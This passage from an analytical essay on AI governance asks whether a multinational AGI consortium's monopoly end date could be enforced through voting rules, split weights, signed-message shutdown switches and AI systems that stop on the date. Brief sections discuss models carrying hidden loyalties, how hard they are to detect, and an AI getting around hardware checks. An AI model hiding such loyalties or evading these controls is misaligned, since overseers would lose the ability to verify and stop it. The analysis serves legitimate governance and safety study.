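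With slow progress and a small lead, a sunset promise could stay credible for a long time. Chips would remain essential, outside experts would understand most of the consortium's work, and a newcomer might catch up within a year or two. If the members' chance of success fell by only 5% a year, the illustrative condition would hold for about 29 years. The greater danger would be that members felt no urgency and kept postponing the end because the consortium worked well and paid them. The result could resemble Intelsat's slow loss of its monopoly.

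Fast progress can turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. If AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, a developer three months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubles every month, that developer is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every fortnight, about 90 times. Forethought thinks explosive progress after AGI is more likely than not, and argues that even a small lead could then become decisive.

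Under those conditions, five years from AGI to the deadline would be far too long. If the members' chance of success halved every year, the promise in the example would fail after just over two years. The members would also have to rely on outdated information when deciding, because an inspection report could describe a model that the consortium had already replaced several times.

However, members might lose control more slowly than AI capability grew. Forethought notes that a leading project's power would depend partly on whether it could keep improving without help from third parties. Better software does not by itself supply electricity or build a chip factory. If such physical bottlenecks lasted several years after AGI, members would have more time than the pace of software progress suggested. They might have much less if the consortium also learned to automate construction and defence.

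The ban would widen the consortium's lead every year, even if progress at the frontier were slow. The more favourable column of the table might therefore describe only the monopoly's early years, so even founders who expected slow progress would have a reason to choose an early deadline.

### Divided interests and reputation

The consortium would include a board, managers, contractors and several governments that distrusted one another, but the argument so far treats it as a single actor. Forethought gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies should be less likely than a single country to become authoritarian. First, each member fears that another will disempower it, so they all demand safeguards. Second, few democratic leaders want to become autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one leader chosen at random.

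The argument about the median leader is strong when the members have equal votes. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of having such ambitions, the chance that at least five did would be below one in a thousand. But under the draft treaty, the United States alone would have a majority for most decisions. The chance would still be 10% for those decisions, because only one leader's character would matter.

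Voting gives no such protection against a wish that most leaders share, such as keeping a profitable monopoly for a few more years. If each of nine leaders independently had a 60% chance of favouring an extension, there would be a 73% chance that a majority favoured it. The leaders would also influence one another and see the same warnings from the consortium, which could make agreement more likely.

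If all nine founders wanted to postpone the deadline, the draft would make that fairly easy. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders would have 15% between them. Their combined 67% is just above the two thirds needed to amend the treaty, so they would need no votes from other members.

Internal divisions can even make the monopoly harder to end. Powell describes a state with two factions, one of them in power. War would leave the whole country worse off, but victory would help the ruling faction stay in office, so it may choose war to get a larger share of a smaller total. The leading group in a consortium might reason the same way. For example, ending the monopoly might produce benefits worth 100, of which the leading group would get 40, while continuing it would produce only 80, of which the leading group would get 60. The others would gain 40 if the monopoly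 ended, so they could pay the leading group the 20 it would lose and still be better off. But, as in Acemoglu's account, the leading group might refuse because it could not rely on the others to pay once it had given up control.

Reputation is a more promising safeguard. Acemoglu finds that a ruler may respect property without outside enforcement if people would stop cooperating after a betrayal. In a simplified version of his calculation, a ruler can either seize 100 now and get nothing afterwards, or collect 15 every year. If the ruler values next year's income at 90% of this year's, the yearly payments are worth 150 in total, so the ruler does better by not seizing the property. If the figure is 80%, they are worth only 75, and the ruler seizes everything.

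Leaders who expect to lose office soon have less reason to protect a long-term reputation. If the more patient ruler also has a 20% chance of being replaced each year, the yearly payments are worth only about 54 to that ruler. Elected governments often have such short horizons, although parties and civil services outlast individual ministers and may care more about the country's reputation. A government that broke the sunset promise could find it harder to sign later treaties on trade, defence or AI.

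Reputation protects people only if they can still punish a betrayal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would prefer peace to a duel. Repeated encounters do not make them trustworthy, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and cannot retaliate. A consortium would have good reason to keep its word if it needed its members' money, chips and engineers every year, but much less reason if breaking its promise once could make it independent of them.

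Chip suppliers can currently withhold the most useful form of cooperation. Forethought describes the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML as irreplaceable for now, but notes that this could change if the United States built its own industry or already owned enough chips to develop AGI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* similarly concludes that human workers keep their bargaining power only while an AI system cannot get the same cooperation from someone else. A supplier would likewise lose its leverage over a consortium once the consortium found a second source.

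### More members inside, fewer rivals outside

Founders might hope to solve these problems by admitting more countries. Each new member would bring its own officials, courts and interests, which would make it harder for one government to take over the project in secret. If members kept data centres on their own soil, some could also refuse an unlawful order. These are advantages over a monopoly run by one country, where a change of government could remove most of the safeguards at once.

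But every capable country that joined would stop being an outside check. Forethought points out that outsiders could restrain a leading country by threatening war or withholding components for making chips, and could demand access to the model weights in return. Once they joined, they would be making those threats against a project they partly owned. Even without pressure from its partners, a member's share of the profits could make it reluctant to do so. The eight smaller founders would hold an average of nearly 2% each, which would be worth almost $19 billion a year on a hypothetical annual profit of $1 trillion.

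The draft's founding members would cover almost the whole chip supply chain, except for Taiwan, which the proposal leaves out to make it easier for China to join. If Taiwan joined later, the consortium would include every country that now has an essential role in making the most advanced chips, and no outsider could stop chip production by refusing to sell a vital part. Until then, Taiwan would be an uncertain check on the consortium, because it relies heavily on the United States for its security.

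China's membership would involve a similar trade-off. It would reduce the risk that two blocs raced each other to AGI or went to war over it, which is one of the best arguments for a broad consortium. But it would also bring in the only country outside the founding group with several companies close to the frontier. If the combined project later refused to end its monopoly, there might be nobody left with both the technical skill and the independence to compete. Forethought warns more generally that an institution covering the whole world would lose the outside pressure that has often brought about change.

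The effect of extra members also depends on the voting rule. If each of nine founders independently had a 70% chance of supporting a proposal, the chance that all nine would support it would be only 4%. A unanimity rule would therefore almost guarantee that the monopoly ended if the vote was needed to extend it, or that it continued if the vote was needed to end it.

Hadshar and Davidson, who analyse a single Western project, ask what would stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. They had not seen any plans that seemed nearly strong enough. The problem is worst for checks that consist only of votes and reporting duties, since a consortium that had decided not to step down could ignore a vote. It would be harder to ignore a member that controlled a data centre or the supply of an essential machine.

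An internal check could therefore replace an outside rival only if a member could use it alone without doing itself too much harm. Few of the smaller founders clearly could. A Dutch ban on exporting chipmaking machines, for instance, would not stop the chips already installed, and Dutch hospitals might depend on those chips. A consortium that left out two or three capable countries would be easier to end, but it would give up some of the safety that justified the monopoly, because those countries could start the race that the founders wanted to avoid.

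## Design measures that could keep the end date enforceable

A safeguard is worth having if it passes three tests. It must strengthen at least one of the four things needed to end the monopoly: willing members, knowledge, power and a substitute. People who want the monopoly to continue must not be able to remove the safeguard. And it must still work at the deadline, when the consortium may be far stronger than at its founding. Researchers have suggested many safeguards for a central AGI project, but few clearly pass all three tests.

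### Keys, data centres and shutdown switches

MacAskill's plan would give the nine founding members some physical control over the project, to stop the United States from taking it over once it has built AGI. Each member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, if that proves technically feasible, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

He suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a key in a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and six a more complicated curve of the same family. Each founder receives one point, so any six can reconstruct the curve and read the key, while five together learn nothing about the key. Four founders could therefore keep the weights locked by refusing to cooperate.

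The lock protects only stored copies, because chips need the decrypted weights to run a model. A consortium that wanted to continue past its deadline would probably have its best model running already, and it would also have each new model unencrypted during training. The lock would give the founders real power at the deadline only if the hardware required fresh keys every few weeks and inspectors made sure that no unlocked copy existed elsewhere. The lock could also obstruct an orderly ending, because four founders could refuse to release weights that a successor needed to keep essential services running.

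Spreading the data centres across member countries, as the draft treaty requires, is simpler. The consortium could not easily move a building out of Japan or Germany. But half of the computing power would be in the United States, and that might be enough for the consortium to continue. If its total computing power doubled every five months, as that of the largest training runs has recently, and the other founders closed every data centre on their soil, the consortium would still have as much computing power as it had five months earlier.

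MacAskill's shutdown switches could also cover the American half, though he suspects the United States would refuse them. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. The United States might accept this arrangement more readily because no other country could destroy its chips, but for the same reason the arrangement would do little to stop the United States from continuing past the end date.

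The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a switch that works the other way round. Several countries each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres run only while enough messages keep arriving. If nine founders held keys and four messages were required, any six founders could stop the machines by staying silent. If six messages were required, any four founders could. Bostrom designed this to protect foreign investors from an American seizure, but it suits a sunset clause well because the consortium would need continuing consent to operate. The keys could also expire on the end date.

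Whoever controls the building could try to remove such a switch. Engineers might replace the component that checks the messages, and an AI good at finding software flaws might get around the check or steal a government's key. Building the check into the chips would make this harder, at least until the consortium could make its own chips. Members would also hesitate to switch off machines that their hospitals used. The founders could reduce that problem by keeping training and everyday services in separate data centres and putting the strictest switches in the training centres.

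### Voting rules that favour an ending

If adopting the draft's definitive arrangements counts as a major decision, as amending the treaty does, it needs two thirds of the votes. The United States, with 52%, could then block any proposal. If the interim arrangement continued during the deadlock, the United States could preserve the monopoly without openly breaking any promise.

If the exclusive right lapsed by default, voting against every successor would bring the monopoly's end closer instead of delaying it. To extend the monopoly, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. Forethought's document is inconsistent about whether those votes would be enough. In the summary of the proposal, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the treaty text leaves out the second condition.

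| Aim | Treaty text | Summary of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the end date | Two thirds of the votes, so the United States needs 14.7 points from any other members | The same, plus six of the nine founders |
| Block a postponement the United States wants | More than a third of the votes, which the eight smaller founders lack with 15% | Any four founders |
| Adopt a successor without the United States | Impossible | Impossible |

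Under the treaty text, the United States could postpone the deadline with the support of later members that had bought enough equity, even if all eight of the other founders objected. The version in the summary is much safer because the United States would need at least five of the other founders to agree, however much equity its supporters owned. If each of the eight independently had a 60% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least five would agree is 59%. If the treaty required seven, the chance would fall to 11%.

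The treaty text might even let the United States decide alone. Companies may buy equity but may not vote, and the draft doesn't specify whether votes are a share of all equity or only of the equity that countries hold. In the second case, the American share of the vote would be above two thirds at the start, before any of the 23 percentage points on offer were sold. It would also reach two thirds if companies, rather than countries, bought 22 of those points. Founders could avoid this by fixing each country's votes in advance. Forethought recommends this too, but to stop countries from gaining votes through rapid population growth after AGI.

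Intelsat's voting rules suggest another improvement. Forethought notes that some important decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, needed America's partners to supply 12.5% of the votes, but this fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it forever.

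A consortium could require a larger majority for each successive extension. The first might need two thirds of the votes, the second three quarters and the third 85%. The United States would need 14.7, 23 and 33 percentage points from the other members, respectively. This would counter the tendency for each extension to make the next one easier, but only if changing the thresholds were at least as hard as meeting them. Otherwise, members could remove the stricter rules through the ordinary two-thirds amendment.

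The draft also lists enforcement of the organisation's agreements as a major decision, so the United States could block a vote to enforce the end date. A better treaty would authorise each member to act on its own once the date had passed, for example by closing data centres, withholding its key and licensing developers at home.

Letting the exclusive right lapse by default would be less frightening if safety rules continued afterwards. The founders could agree that, without a renewal, a licensing system would replace the exclusive right and apply the same tests to the consortium and any newcomer. A country that wanted to keep the monopoly could then no longer claim that the only alternative to an extension was an uncontrolled race.

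### A developer that only trains base models

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a single project to safety testing and pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text and other data. Several private companies would then adapt the resulting base models and sell them. Davidson describes the idea in more detail as the "Pre-Training Project". The project would check its models for catastrophic risks and do only the further training needed for its own work, such as creating AI agents for research. At least six companies would do everything else, from building products to testing their safety for particular uses.

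This would weaken several kinds of entrenchment. The project would have no customers whose opinions it could influence and no monopoly profits to spend on lobbying. Hospitals could choose between suppliers, and the companies would employ engineers who knew the models well. Some of those companies might want to train their own base models, which would give them a reason to campaign for the project's monopoly to end, as MCI campaigned against AT&T's.

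The six licensed companies might also come to like the arrangement, because they would get base models without having to fund the training and the licences would keep competitors out. In Stigler's account of regulation, firms in that position lobby to preserve the rules. Founders could reduce this risk by licensing any company that met the safety requirements, instead of limiting licences to a fixed number of companies.

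The most serious gap is the exception for AI research agents. The project would still have the best automated researchers in the world, and nobody outside it would have the means to reproduce its work. Davidson himself says more work is needed on whether the project's power could be limited this way.

The plan would be more likely to survive a dispute if the companies held the model weights, because they could continue to serve their customers for years. If they could only send requests to the project's computers, the project could cut them off. Hadshar and Davidson propose requiring a leading developer that has competitors to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model, which would limit how far ahead it could get.

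Such a rule would keep an exclusive developer's lead in effective compute at a factor of ten, however long the monopoly lasted. If effective compute grew eightfold a year, it would take about 13 months to grow tenfold, so the licensed companies would be roughly a year behind. With a ban alone, the gap could grow to more than a thousandfold in five years.

The rule would be hardest to uphold during an intelligence explosion. MacAskill thinks algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that speed, the consortium would have to hand over models only about ten weeks after building them, perhaps before anyone knew how dangerous they were. The consortium would have a reasonable argument for an exemption, and members might have no independent way to judge that argument. More copies would also give thieves more opportunities to steal the models.

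### Limits on profit, advertising and lobbying

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest restricting a single project's right to make money, pay for advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby. These restrictions would help keep member governments willing to end the monopoly. Auditors could check compliance with most of the restrictions by reading the consortium's accounts, without understanding its technology.

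A profit limit would also reduce what the consortium gained by staying past the end date. In the earlier example, where the members' chance of success fell by 20% a year, halving that gain would extend the longest enforceable sunset from 6.7 to 9.8 years. The limit would have to cover the members too, because they receive the profits under the draft treaty. The treaty could, for instance, direct all profits after the end date to countries with no vote on an extension.

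Capping investors' returns would make it harder to fund the consortium, which under the draft treaty would sell equity in stages to finance larger and larger training runs. Investors would pay less for shares with capped returns, and governments might have to make up the difference at a time when a single run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

A ban on lobbying would also not cover much of the consortium's influence, which could come through ordinary conversations with its models and routine briefings for ministries. Davidson and colleagues recommend that the model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave, require the model to be truthful and contain no instructions to influence users covertly. Users should always be able to read the specification. Critics could then test the models against it, although training data might introduce a mild bias without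 any instruction.

### Safeguards against people inside the project

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid a single AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. For a government that builds one anyway, Davidson and colleagues give four pieces of advice:

- Centralise as little as possible. A partnership with private companies is better than nationalisation, and several organisations should sell access to the models.
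- Put the project under several public bodies, including legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries.
- Write formal rules for the use of AI. It should obey the law, serve no politician's or party's private ends, and be available to more than one institution.
- Divide power among the project's leaders. A legislature could approve the appointment and removal of the most senior ones, and the largest decisions could need several signatures.

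Another proposal is to have different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Someone who wanted to build a secret loyalty into the AI would then need help from several teams. If the project had a sunset clause, it would also still include people who could refuse to continue after the deadline and tell outsiders what was happening.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also require the project to present evidence of safety before each new stage of development, and would let technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency halt. If the treaty required member governments to approve each stage, the consortium would need their permission to continue, much as it would need their messages under Bostrom's scheme. She recommends that planners think about the end state from the beginning and that the project develop ways to verify international limits on AI,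 including controls built into chips. Members could use the same tools to check that the consortium had stopped.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because no leader could remove government oversight single-handedly and partly because leaders may never think of seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. They also warn that safeguards are less likely to last if they slow the work, which is a reason to make them efficient.

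Their advice deals with one person or a small group acting against everyone else. But a consortium could miss its deadline with the approval of its board, its courts and most of its members. Divided authority would do little to prevent that, although it would help stop managers from hiding evidence from members that wanted to leave.

### AI systems that carry out the ending

AI systems might also enforce the end date. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses lasting goals, including some that eventually require an institution to stop. Developers could build such a goal into the systems that do the consortium's work. These systems would help train frontier models until the end date and refuse afterwards, unless the members had validly voted for an extension.

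Refusal is a fairly safe job to give an AI, because a mistaken refusal would only delay the consortium while members sorted out the problem. An AI with authority to seize data centres or override governments could do far more damage by mistake, and whoever controlled it would have a weapon. A duty to report would be a modest addition. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. The consortium's systems could similarly alert every member if someone tried to change the end date or continue work after it.

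Members would first have to verify the design by reading the specification, testing the model on disputes about the deadline, and searching its training data and internal workings for a hidden loyalty. Nobody yet has a reliable method for that search. Under a monopoly, the consortium would also know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect hidden loyalties, and an AI that helped with the audit might have one itself. The best time for this work would be early, while outsiders still understood the systems.

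To guard against later changes to a model, Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of it immediately after training. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one of them. Members could keep copies of the code in several countries and regularly compare it with the running model. A match would show that nobody had altered the model since training, but not that the model was sound to begin with or that the consortium wasn't running another one elsewhere.

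New models make this examination much harder, because the consortium might replace its systems several times a year and each replacement would need the same examination. Members could instead keep one thoroughly tested model as a supervisor, but it would soon be supervising systems more capable than itself. To avoid this problem, the consortium could bar each new model from research until the members had approved it, but that would slow progress.

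Some disputes about the end date would remain however well the AI worked. Davidson and colleagues discuss three ways for an AI to handle an unclear rule. It could follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rule, which gives them great power. It could predict what an official committee would decide, which gives that power to the committee. Or it could interpret the text on its own and risk accepting a loophole that nobody had foreseen. Davidson and colleagues recommend searching for as many difficult cases as possible in advance. A fixed date would leave fewer of these than a rule that depended on the arrival of AGI. Even then, the AI would need to get the date from a source its operators could not falsify, such as signed messages from the members.

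A faithful AI would also be limited by the rule it enforced. It could prevent managers from ignoring the members, but it could not make the members want to keep the end date. Under the draft's treaty text, it would accept a postponement approved by the United States and a few later members. If the founders instead allowed no extension at all, the AI might stop the consortium's safety work in the middle of an emergency.

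### Who could undo the safeguards

All these measures face Hadshar and Davidson's objection that a single project's safeguards are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". The strength of this objection depends on who could undo each measure.

| Measure | What it strengthens | Who could undo it | Effect on a strong consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split weights | Power | Anyone with an unlocked copy | Weak, unless the hardware keeps asking for new keys |
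| Data centres in several countries | Power | Members that vote to build elsewhere | Moderate, falling as the remaining chips do more |
| Signed messages | Power | Whoever can alter the hardware | Strong until the consortium can replace or bypass the check |
| Lapse by default | Members' ability to end the right | Enough votes to amend the treaty | Strong in law, but dependent on other measures in practice |
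| Weights held by several firms | Substitute and knowledge | The consortium, for future models only | Strong for services that already exist |
| Limits on profit and lobbying | Willing members | The members | Weak against influence through the models |
| AI that stops on the date | Power | Whoever can retrain or replace it | Unknown until someone can verify such a system |

Hadshar and Davidson's objection is strongest against rules that the consortium applies to itself or that a majority of members can repeal. It is weaker against weights that companies already hold, because a vote cannot remove them. Signed messages fall between the two, since they bind the consortium only as long as the hardware acts on them.

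Competition also depends partly on policy. Hadshar and Davidson worry that one of several competing developers could pull far ahead once AI did its research. They suggest outside oversight, cheap access to the leader's models and compulsory sale of older weights, all of which a government would have to enforce. The competitive market they prefer would therefore need some of the same rules as a monopoly. But other developers would exist from the start, with staff, data centres and a commercial reason to complain when someone broke the rules.

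### Doing without a monopoly

If there are several AGI developers, none of them has to promise to step down. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively prefer this arrangement for the West. They think a single project would probably do more harm by concentrating power than good by reducing risk, but they emphasise that they are very uncertain. In one version, developers would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. That body could become too strict or favour established companies, but it would have no models to sell and no AI workforce of its own.

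The drawback is the racing that a monopoly was meant to prevent. A regulator could order all licensed developers to pause together, giving everyone more time for safety work, but only in countries that accepted its authority. Hadshar and Davidson think such regulation is feasible and that competition also has safety benefits, since companies examine one another's systems and publish research to look responsible. They add that a single Western project might lead China to speed up. This argument would be weaker against a consortium that included China.

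Much of the disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is without a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledge that a higher figure could change their conclusion. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he drafted his proposal. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. If either is true, a monopoly would add less safety while carrying the same danger of entrenchment.

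Governments could also add a developer instead of merging the existing ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes a joint project for mid-sized economies that cannot individually keep up with the United States and China. The European Union plans five data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. By the estimate quoted earlier, a training run at the draft treaty's limit needs at least 200,000 chips, so the five together would have more than enough, if the project could use them as one. The *Blueprint* also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China.

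Such a project would give its members a substitute and independent expertise without banning anyone else. Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment, and project that the leading computer cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. The project would also add another competitor to the race. Countries that later joined a consortium could keep such a project as a fallback, but only if the treaty allowed it to keep training large models.

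Bostrom's Open Global Investment model stays closer to the present system. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. He presents the model as imperfect but quick for governments to adopt, because company law and property rights already exist, while a new treaty organisation might take years to set up. Rival countries would receive part of the profits and some votes, which might make them less desperate to win. Bostrom doubts that this would currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

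The model has two versions, and he does not favor either. The version with many companies keeps competition and most of the risk of racing. In the other, the government would help one company get ahead, restrict its competitors and perhaps let it buy them. That company would be an exclusive developer with no end date.

Bostrom's protections for investors would make this single company even harder to end. The host government would promise not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Data centres abroad and foreign-held keys would make a seizure less rewarding. These measures are meant to stop a government from taking what investors have paid for, but they would also obstruct one with good reasons to break up a monopoly. The government could still regulate the company and block dangerous products. Founders who chose this version would need to write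 an end date for the company's special privileges into its charter before selling any shares, so that investors knew what they were buying.

A general halt would avoid both a monopoly and a race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states stop dangerous advances in AI for everyone until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Nobody would have an exclusive right, so no developer could use better models to defend its position. States would still have to detect cheating and agree on when the danger had passed. They would have less experience of advanced systems than a consortium would, but they would not have to rely on the word of an organisation that profited from the ban.
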